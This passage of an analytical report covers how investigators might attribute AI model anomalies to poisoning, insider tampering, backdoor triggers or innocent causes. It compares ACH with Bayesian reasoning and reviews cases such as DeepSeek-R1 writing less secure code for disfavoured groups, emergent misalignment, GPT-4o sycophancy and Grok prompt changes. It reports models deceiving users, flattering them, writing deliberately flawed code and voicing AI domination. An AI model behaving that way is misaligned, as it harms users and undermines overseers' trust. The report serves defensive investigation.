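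These features do raise suspicion of fondfbr.ru, but probably by very little, because innocent sites often have them too. Let's Encrypt is among the most popular certificate providers. Its standard certificates have long lasted 90 days, so regular renewal mostly shows that somebody set up the software properly. The evidence table nevertheless lists the certificates twice, once for their type and once for their renewal. The IP address is an equally strong reason to suspect the other 1,700 sites that share it.

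Suppose, for illustration, that one small Russian website in 1,000 belongs to an influence operation, and that each of the four features is 1.5 times as common among those sites as among the rest. If the features were independent, finding all four would multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5, and raise the chance that the site belonged to an operation to about 1 in 200. But a customer who buys a cheap hosting package may get the registrar, the shared address and the free certificate together. Those three features would then count as one, and the chance would be only about 1 in 450. By contrast, a single feature that was 1,000 times as common among influence sites would raise the chance to about one half.

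The association with Prigozhin is much closer to that last kind of evidence, and it did not come from the certificates or the IP address. Smith and colleagues are probably right about fondfbr.ru, but most of the technical table adds little to their case. To support their claim that common features add up, they would need to show how common those features are among innocent sites, and they don't.

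For AI models, the equivalents of a free certificate are a popular base model, a widely used public dataset and standard training software. A suspicious model may well have been built with all three, but so have thousands of models that nobody suspects.

### The matrix for a model anomaly

To fit an AI model, the framework's behavioural column has to change to cover both what the model does and what people did to it. In an influence operation, the operator is responsible for the posts directly, whereas a saboteur affects a model's outputs only indirectly, because they come from a training run that the developer usually carried out.

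The matrix below is this text's own adaptation of Pamment and Smith's, and nobody has tested it on a real case.

| Source and who can use it | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: outside researcher, developer, government | Published weights, file hashes, public training data | Outputs under repeated testing, public edit histories | Who benefits, the developer's ownership and possible motives | Libel, limits on testing, risk of publicising a trigger |
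| Proprietary: developer, or government by warrant | Private weights, checkpoints, training data and logs | Customers' conversations, what staff and suppliers did to data and code | Internal messages, staff grievances, supplier contracts | Customers' privacy, employment law, commercial interests |
| Classified: government | Signals intelligence on a saboteur's computers | Intercepts and informants' reports on how a group plans its tampering | Secret assessments of a foreign state's aims | Protection of sources, diplomatic consequences |

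An outside researcher can fill in only the top row. If the developer has published the weights, the researcher can examine them. If not, the technical cell may contain little beyond the developer's own statements, and most of the evidence will be the model's outputs. These may show that an anomaly exists and when it appears, but they seldom show how it got there.

The developer has the best view of the cause because it holds the training data and the logs, but it sees only its own systems. Palmertz's *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* uses the term "linkage blindness" for an analyst's failure to connect related incidents over time. Two developers that don't share information could easily miss that the same person had tampered with both their models. A developer also has interests of its own. Pamment and Smith observe that platforms benefit from presenting influence operations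 as isolated anomalies rather than as flaws in how the platform works. An AI company has a similar reason to blame a lone intruder for a problem caused by its own careless data collection, so someone outside the company should assess the developer's motives.

A government can in principle obtain the evidence in every row of the table, and is the most likely to learn a saboteur's name. But it may still need the developer's help to interpret the logs and checkpoints, and it may be unable to show its evidence. Pamment and Smith think governments are unlikely to publish any technical data about an influence operation, because exposing an intelligence agency's methods can get people killed. Outsiders would then have to accept the name without seeing the evidence, much as researchers now do when a platform attributes an operation.

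In the payments firm's case, the developer had technical evidence from retraining the model and behavioural evidence that someone had used a stolen password at night and switched off a filter, which meets the rule of two categories. But both came from the developer's records, and an employee able to alter those records could have faked both. An investigation of a model should therefore look for support from a second row as well as a second column. The payments firm's saved prompts and answers would be a modest start, since nobody at the developer could have edited the firm's copy.

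## How are competing explanations tested, and does the method improve judgement?

People who settle early on one explanation tend to notice whatever supports it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it is often blamed for the mistaken intelligence judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to counter this bias. Government handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend ACH, and an investigator could apply it to a misbehaving model with little adaptation. But psychologists who have tested it have found little evidence that it improves judgement.

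### Heuer's eight steps

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, set out the procedure as analysts now learn it:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working along one row at a time, mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as irrelevant.
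4. Delete evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and consider whether to combine hypotheses or add new ones.
5. Add up the inconsistent marks for each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is provisionally the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is compared with the others, and why the weaker ones lost.
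8. Name future observations that would strengthen or weaken the conclusion.

Step four contains Heuer's central idea, which is that evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help the analyst decide which one is true. In the invented case of the payments firm, the unsafe queries were alarming, but the model would have written them whether someone planted the 300 examples or a contractor collected them by accident. An analyst deciding between those two explanations would delete the row for the unsafe queries and keep the row for the stolen password.

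Step five is more contentious, because analysts count the evidence against each explanation and ignore the evidence for it. Heuer took this approach from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a general claim, such as "all swans are white", but never prove it. Critics reply that investigators seldom test general claims and more often test claims about one event, such as "an employee planted these examples". Few single facts would refute that claim, but a draft of the examples on the employee's laptop would strongly support it.

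The word "consistent" is also ambiguous. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that nobody has defined it. One analyst may take it to mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, and a third only that the two seem to match.

### Nine explanations for a model anomaly

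An investigator who already suspects sabotage may never write down the more ordinary explanations, so the hypotheses should be listed with care. There appears to be no standard list for model anomalies. The nine below are inferred from the ways models go wrong, with examples from a coding model that writes unsafe queries for one customer.

| Hypothesis | What would have happened | What would count against it |
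|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | The customer checked too few answers, or its checking tool flags safe code | The difference persists in a larger test whose markers don't know which answers are which |
| Serving fault | The software that runs the model garbles the customer's requests | The same weights write unsafe queries on a clean installation |
| Changed prompt | Someone edited the standing instructions | The fault remains when testers remove the instructions |
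| Side effect of ordinary training | The model drew a bad general lesson from sound data | Retraining without one small set of examples removes the fault |
| Accidental data contamination | Someone collected faulty code without noticing | Someone disguised where the files came from |
| Outside poisoning | An outsider planted examples in public or supplied data | The examples never existed outside the developer's systems |
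| Insider tampering | An employee added the examples | Public copies are older than the developer's own |
| Developer's policy | Managers wanted the model to treat this customer differently | Staff penalised the behaviour during training |
| The model's own strategy | The model writes bad code on purpose, for a goal it acquired in training | The fault is the same whether or not the model has reason to think anyone is checking |

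The nine explanations don't meet Heuer's requirement that only one can be true. A careless employee and a malicious supplier can both contribute to the same fault, and a manager who secretly orders a bias in the model is both an insider and someone who sets policy.

The list also mixes questions of cause, intent and identity. Accidental contamination, outside poisoning and insider tampering can all produce the behaviour through the same bad examples. If retraining without those examples removed the behaviour, that would be strong evidence against a serving fault, but it would not help an investigator choose among the three. Two matrices would probably work better than one, the first for what produced the behaviour and the second for how that cause arose and whether anyone intended it.

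### What happened when researchers tested ACH

Dhami and colleagues recruited fifty analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had on average 14 months' experience. A random half received a half-day of ACH training before the test, and the rest received it afterwards. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve of the man's traits (such as his age group and languages), and the percentage of each tribe that had each trait. If the traits are independent, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

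Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have led about six in each group to choose it. The population shares were crucial because the twelve facts alone slightly favour Acanda, which had only 5% of the population. ACH has no step for using such figures. Three trained analysts used the shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts.

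Counting marks also loses detail. If an analyst marks a fact as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members share it, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie with five marks each. Twenty of the trained analysts ended up with at least one tie, compared with three of the 16 untrained analysts who ranked all four tribes.

The training did have some benefits. Twenty-three trained analysts took account of all twelve facts, compared with 17 untrained analysts, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But just five trained analysts followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. The researchers could check the reasoning of 16 untrained analysts and found no such mismatch.

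The fifty analysts also gave a percentage for each tribe. Karvetski and Mandel describe the ACH group's answers as less coherent and marginally less accurate. The four percentages should have added up to 100, but they averaged 177 in the ACH group and 154 in the group that didn't use it. The average error was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. With only 25 people in each group, chance could explain either gap, so this is better evidence that ACH didn't help than that it did harm. The ACH group was much better at judging which facts were useful, but the analysts who were best at this were no more accurate about the tribes.

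Real evidence rarely comes as exact percentages. In their own experiment, Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check rating one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants graded on the Admiralty System, which Unit 42 also uses. Because the cases had no correct answers, Karvetski and Mandel measured whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another and with the probabilities the participant had earlier assigned to each phrase and grade.

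ACH didn't improve judgement on any measure. When two cases contained the same evidence with the labels swapped, the ACH users' answers differed by 22 percentage points on average and the other group's by 18. The difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they had rated as no better than a coin toss had about 30% of the effect of a certain one. Karvetski and Mandel didn't measure this in the other group, so ACH may not be the cause.

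The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. This result is more worrying for attribution, because counting a shared IP address and shared name servers as two links between websites can be the same mistake.

Another trial, which Karvetski and Mandel cite, tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give evidence more weight because of when it arrived. The possibility that someone was lying had the strongest influence on how far participants believed a piece of information.

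Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, studied only the matrix. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same two hypotheses and twelve pieces of evidence in one of three layouts. The answer that people reach by counting only supporting evidence was chosen by 62% of those given Heuer's layout, 67% of those given plain text, and 39% of those given the matrix turned on its side, so that each hypothesis had its own row. Turning the matrix would be a very easy improvement, though nobody has yet repeated the result with larger matrices.

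In a second study, Dhami and colleagues gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed supporting and conflicting evidence together, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly all of those who weighed both changed their answer when the evidence became less credible, but only a third of those who counted conflicting evidence alone did so. Many analysts may therefore not have the bias that ACH is meant to correct, and its rule of counting only conflicting evidence could worsen some analysts' judgement.

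Some earlier results were more favourable to Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) mentions a 2000 paper by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, who compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people with no professional experience of analysis, and the study had just 24 participants. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might be useful.

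### The case for keeping it

Heuer promised better answers, and in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he also recommends the method for controversial issues, where analysts want "to leave an audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. An accusation of sabotage is controversial, and a developer that blames an employee may have to justify itself in court. The trail may not record the real reasoning, as the nine analysts whose conclusions contradicted their matrices show. But the researchers could spot those contradictions only because the analysts had written their matrices down.

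Heuer also thought that a matrix helps a team because it can show where two analysts disagree. This is plausible for a model investigation, where a machine-learning engineer and a security officer may read the same log differently, but there is little evidence for it. Dhami and colleagues found one relevant experiment, in which nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH and still showed confirmation bias. The experiment had no comparison group using another method, so it can't show whether ACH reduced the bias.

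Another reply is that the experiments are too artificial. Dhami and colleagues answer that a method which fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. This is only partly convincing, because the easy problem did not require analysts to come up with hypotheses, which might be where ACH is most useful. They already had the four hypotheses, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed them. In a real investigation, the true explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

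A trial with 191 law students, which Dhami and colleagues summarise, did let participants choose what evidence to collect. Students with and without training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were equally keen to look for facts that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix. No experiment has studied a team during a months-long inquiry with hundreds of items of evidence, and none has involved an AI model.

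Given these results, an investigator has good reason to keep the list of hypotheses, the matrix and the check on critical assumptions, but to replace the counting in step five.

### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Among the alternatives that Dhami and colleagues suggest is Bayesian reasoning. The analyst begins with prior odds, meaning how probable one hypothesis is compared with another before seeing the new evidence. For each piece of evidence, the analyst then estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

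odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which is Heuer's central idea in numerical form. But Bayes' rule also covers evidence that is "consistent" with two hypotheses and still ten times as probable under one of them. Britain's Defence Intelligence comes close to this in its handbook by telling analysts to ask, "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would this evidence be?" Its analysts then score the answers from 0 to 4 and add the scores, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied.

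The payments firm example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the developer has found the 300 bad examples but hasn't yet looked at the access logs. The examples may have got in by accident, through an outside attack, or through an employee. Based on past incidents, the developer gives these hypotheses starting probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Investigators then establish three facts and estimate the probability of each fact under each hypothesis. An analyst using ACH marks a fact as inconsistent with a hypothesis if its probability under that hypothesis is below 50%. All the figures are invented.

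| | Accident | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples involve only one customer's library | 30%, inconsistent | 90%, consistent | 90%, consistent |
| All the examples contain the same flaw | 40%, inconsistent | 80%, consistent | 80%, consistent |
| The file has no delivery record | 30%, inconsistent | 30%, inconsistent | 90%, consistent |
| **Inconsistent marks** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Starting probability** | 90% | 9% | 1% |
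| **Probability by Bayes' rule** | 56% | 33% | 11% |

Counting ranks the insider first and the accident last, and Bayes' rule reverses that order. The first fact is three times as probable with an insider as with an accident, the second is twice as probable and the third three times, so the combined ratio is 3 × 2 × 3, or 18. But the insider started at odds of 1:90 against an accident, and multiplying by 18 only raises those odds to 18:90, or 1:5. For an outsider, the combined ratio is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, which raises the odds from 9:90 to 54:90. If all three hypotheses had started equally probable, Bayes' rule would have produced the same order as counting and given the insider a probability of 72%.

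The result therefore depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the developer had put outsiders and insiders at 5% each, the accident and the insider would have tied. Nobody has good figures for how often a model anomaly turns out to be sabotage. A developer can count its own past cases, but any sabotage it missed will be counted as an accident. Investigators would do better to try a range of starting probabilities and report whether the order of the hypotheses stays the same. ACH doesn't avoid the problem, since an analyst who ignores starting probabilities in effect treats them as equal.

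Multiplication is also valid only if the facts are independent under each hypothesis. The first two may not be, because a contractor who copied one sloppy file would produce both. If investigators counted them as one fact, with the percentages in the first row, the probability of an accident would rise from 56% to 71%.

Next, the investigators find the stolen password in the access logs. Suppose this is a thousand times less probable in an accident than in either kind of attack. The probability of an accident falls to about 0.1%, but the odds of an outsider versus an insider stay at 3 to 1, because the finding is equally probable in both kinds of attack.

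Bayesian reasoning is harder than counting, and people often do it badly without help. Karvetski and Mandel found that their participants' probability judgements generally stayed much closer to 50% than their own estimates of the evidence required. They also cite an experiment in which analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses and then chose one. Only 53% chose the more probable hypothesis in all eight problems, but 83% did after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

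### Correcting and combining estimates

An organisation can also improve estimates after its analysts have made them. In the tribe experiment, recalibrating each analyst's four percentages so that they added up to 100 reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Simply dividing each figure by the total of the four did slightly better, at 13. For example, estimates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% would become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

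The researchers then averaged the recalibrated answers of all fifty analysts, and the error fell to 9 points, 61% below where it began. Averaging groups of three gave most of the benefit. The size of the improvement is a little misleading, because averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a better order, which averaging random numbers never did. The test had only one problem with one correct set of answers, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. In Karvetski and Mandel's experiment on correlated clues, averages of people's estimates from before they used ACH were more accurate than averages of their estimates from afterwards.

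Three investigators looking into suspected sabotage could each write down a probability for every hypothesis before discussing the case, then rescale and average their figures. A wide gap between their figures would be worth investigating, since one investigator is probably relying on information or an assumption that the others are not. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all three share, such as trusting an access log that the saboteur has edited.

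## What explains models that have misbehaved in practice?

To set a starting probability for sabotage, an investigator can look at how earlier anomalies turned out. AI companies have traced several to a cause, usually an innocent one. The most serious public suspicion concerns a Chinese model that seems to write worse code for people the Chinese government dislikes, and it is still unresolved.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibetan control system

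The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of those weights without any filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They told the model who the code was for in 121 different ways, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. A second language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). One person also scored 85 answers by hand, and compared with those scores, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

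R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The customer was irrelevant to all the tasks. Mentions of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's far west, also led to significantly less secure code.

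In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. R1 built a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but no login checks, so anybody could open the panel. Every time they repeated the request, the application had severe flaws, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. CrowdStrike gives no figures for the football site, which makes the comparison hard to assess.

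### How large is the effect?

Each wording produced 250 answers, so the two headline percentages represent about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the customer made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance roughly 3% of the time. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 wordings with the baseline, and one or two of them should look at least this bad by chance. The company says several wordings had significant effects, which is better evidence than any single one. It doesn't publish the results for all 121 wordings or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking a particularly bad example.

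The headline comparison also changes both the place and the type of system. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports figures that CrowdStrike had given the Washington Post two months earlier. Code for industrial control systems, apparently with no group or place named, was vulnerable 22.8% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the rate for Tibet is 4.4 percentage points higher, instead of 8.2. The 4.4-point gap amounts to 11 programs in 250, which chance could easily produce.

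The judge is another weak point. The check on it used 85 hand-scored answers, fewer than one per wording, so it can't show whether the judge was stricter about code for a control system, or for Tibet, than about other code. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge could see who the customer was.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to repeat the experiment. Gersonkroiz and a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried much stronger prompts, including one about an invented water-technology company that promotes Falun Gong, and found no reliable effect. However, their judge rated 85% of R1's programs vulnerable even when the prompt named no customer. If mentioning Tibet multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 1.6, as it did in CrowdStrike's figures,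 the rate would rise only to 90%, and a test with a few hundred answers could miss that. The researchers add that neither of them has a background in security and that their method may be at fault.

The baselines of 19% and 85% for one model can differ this much because the rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as vulnerable. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading Western models on 200 tasks. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to test for. A claim that a model writes "insecure code 27% of the time" therefore means little without a comparison made by the same judge on the same tasks.

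### Could political training have caused it?

When the results appeared in September 2025, Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* listed three explanations that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts had offered the Washington Post. DeepSeek might be sabotaging customers from these groups on government orders. The training data might contain worse code from places such as Tibet. Or the model might have inferred by itself that a rebellious region should get bad code. In November, CrowdStrike wrote that it didn't have enough information to determine the reason. It thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code, and considered "emergent misalignment" a plausible explanation.

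Jan Betley and colleagues introduced that term in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The model then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In some of these answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would deceive its users, not just to write insecure code.

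CrowdStrike proposes an effect in the opposite direction. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. R1 might then have come to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, so that using them in a prompt brings out bad behaviour in general, including insecure code. Betley and colleagues didn't test this, but they did produce a model that misbehaved only when a trigger was present, which makes it more plausible that certain words could have this effect.

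### Five explanations against the evidence

Three more findings help to separate the explanations. R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. A smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, showed similar and often stronger biases. In the Washington Post's figures, the highest rate of flawed code, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State. The table gives each explanation its own row, the layout that reduced one-sided reasoning in the experiment by Dhami and colleagues. The entries are judgements made for this report.

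| Explanation | Falun Gong refusals | Bias in the distilled model | Worst code for Islamic State | CrowdStrike sells security products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Slightly against: a refusal alerts the victim | Fits | Fits, since Beijing opposes the group too | No bearing |
| Side effect of political training | Strongly for | Fits | Fits, if ordinary safety training has the same side effect | No bearing |
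| Associations in the data | Little bearing | Fits, and Llama's own data may contain the same associations | For: most writing about the group is hostile | No bearing |
| Outside poisoning | No bearing | Fits | Against: the attacker would have had to target several unrelated groups | No bearing |
| Measurement error | No bearing | Fits, if the same judge scored both models | Against: the gap is large | Slightly for: an alarming result attracts customers |

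The refusals are the most useful evidence here. R1 sometimes drafted a full plan for Falun Gong's code and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike had no outside filter in place, so R1's training must have produced a special response to that name, as it would have to if the misbehavior were a side effect of political training. A company that wanted to harm Falun Gong in secret would be unlikely to let its model refuse the group's requests so often.

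The distilled model's result is much less useful for telling the five explanations apart, since all of them predict it. The Islamic State figure also needs some caution, because R1 refused 61% of requests for that group. The figure may therefore rest on only about 100 programs, and the tasks R1 agreed to do may have been unusually hard to do safely.

CrowdStrike's interest in winning customers is a reason to doubt its choice of headline, but less of a reason to doubt its explanation, because it would gain more customers by calling the flaws sabotage.

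On this evidence, a modest side effect of political training or of hostile text in the training data is more likely than deliberate design. Measurement error may account for much of the rise to 27.2%. An outsider could also have poisoned the model, since a lone researcher reportedly gave R1 a different backdoor through public code, but nothing in CrowdStrike's results suggests this.

Several tests would help to decide the matter:

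- Testers could attack the finished programs instead of asking a judge about them, and vary the place and the type of system separately.
- They could give the same tasks to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the published model from which DeepSeek built R1. If the gap already exists there, political post-training didn't cause it.
- They could name groups that are unpopular in the West and of no interest to Beijing. If Western models write worse code for those groups, ordinary associations are enough to explain the effect.
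- DeepSeek could retrain R1 without its political examples, and search its data for files that pair these names with flawed code. Such files, with a record of who added them, would be the best evidence of a deliberate attack.

### Later tests on other models

Nobody appears to have run this full set on R1, but two companies have tried parts of it on newer models. The American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American one in May 2026. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130% worse for vulnerabilities when the prompt named a US government agency. Two other Chinese models scored 5% and 20% worse, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 18%. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government work and promotes its own testing, but concedes it has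 no proof of intent.

These results are hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's test, in which R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware. If Chinese developers were carrying out a single policy of sabotage, it would be odd for R1 to favour Americans and Qwen3-Coder to disfavour them. But the two studies used different models and different American customers, so the conflict doesn't rule out such a policy.

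Booz Allen's evidence also has gaps. The company scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs in its technical appendix for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. As a control, it asked for the same tools aimed at Russia instead of China, and it reports that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". But in its own chart of requests on Chinese subjects, no model refuses more than 80% of the time.

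In one example in the appendix, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software. It recalled a rule against military work in its written reasoning, then wrote the code anyway. The code was unusually poor and tried to load six software packages that don't exist. One possible explanation is that a rule that almost triggers a refusal can lower the quality of the work that follows, though one example can't establish this.

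The most direct test so far comes from Hirundo, a company that sells model modification. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder for the same web service, changing only the customer. Hirundo ran each program and attacked it with ready-made exploits, so the results did not depend on an unreliable judge. The attacks succeeded against 70% of the 190 programs for a US defence contractor and 59% of the 190 for a Chinese one. After Hirundo trained the model further to remove its political alignment, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

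That supports the side-effect explanation for Qwen3-Coder, but Luria goes too far in saying it "proves" the cause. Extra training can change many things in a model, and a fair comparison would need a second copy retrained by the same amount on an unrelated subject. A gap can also lose statistical significance without closing. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, lists further limits. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen from eleven because the gap was clearest there. The modified model still wrote worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer, which Hirundo attributes to the type of organisation rather than the country. The study can't show whether anyone intended the gap, and by 1 November 2026 the community had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen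 team.

Models also adjust to their apparent audience in ways that look unplanned. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of political questions. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English. A system prompt that placed the model at a US company generally made the Chinese models' answers less favourable to China. The study tested opinions, not code, but it shows that one irrelevant line about the customer can shift a model's answers.

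Other people have been quicker than the testers to infer intent. Uren reports that US congressman Darin LaHood said CrowdStrike's research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. Luria cites CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely and Booz Allen reported seeing no backdoors. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, an AI-generated entry in a public database, records the affair as an incident of realised harm but calls the intent speculative. All three rely on CrowdStrike's experiment, and only Luria also cites Booz Allen's, so an investigator shouldn't count them as independent evidence of intent.

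### Anomalies whose cause is known

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a harmless anomaly that, like a backdoor, appeared mostly under one condition. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. With GPT-5.4, staff noticed that most mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot, which counted against the possibility that the models were reflecting a fashion on the internet. Those users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common per response for them as for everyone else.

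OpenAI identified the cause by comparing answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, probably because OpenAI reused some of the rewarded answers as training examples. The evidence for the spread is weaker. It is mainly that mentions of the creatures rose at the same time with and without the prompt.

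If the model had produced insecure code instead of goblins, and the Nerdy prompt had been a customer's name, the behaviour would have looked to an outsider very much like the result of a planted trigger. It was also far more concentrated in one context than anything in the DeepSeek results. A behaviour that appears mostly in one context is therefore weak evidence of intent, because developers routinely cause this by rewarding different things in different settings.

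In another case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI first said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

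The record of what went into the update narrowed the search, and withdrawing the update confirmed that something in it was at fault. But OpenAI did not establish which change caused the anomaly. It called its account an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

Anthropic's case shows that several faults can look like one. In August and September 2025, users complained that its model Claude had got worse. One suspicion was that Anthropic had quietly lowered the quality to save computing power. In its report, quoted by Willison (2025), the company denied ever doing this because of demand or server load. Anthropic found three separate faults in its serving systems, which InfoQ (2025) summarises. Some requests went to the wrong kind of server, including 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output.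 A compiler bug disrupted the step that selects likely next words.

Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't fit any single cause. An analyst using ACH would have found evidence inconsistent with each fault, and might have rejected all three correct explanations. Engineers separated the faults by comparing the errors by date, model and type of hardware. The 12 September entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes.

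Elon Musk's company xAI has explained two incidents with its chatbot Grok, and one of them was deliberate. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Musk had made similar claims, and some observers suspected that the company's leadership had ordered the change. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, bypassing the usual review. xAI gave a precise time, which suggests that it relied on a log of changes to the prompt, but it didn't publish the log or name the person. If xAI's account is true, the cause and intent are fairly clear, because an instruction to give a particular political answer is very unlikely to be accidental.

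In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Many people blamed a recent instruction telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI said a software update had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These instructions told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremist users. Engineers identified the responsible lines by testing Grok with parts of the instructions removed, and xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

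### How often is the cause innocent?

The companies say that four of these five incidents were mistakes and that none involved tampering with training data or weights. Five cases are too few for a useful estimate of how often tampering causes anomalies. Even if they were a random sample of all anomalies, the true share caused by such tampering could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

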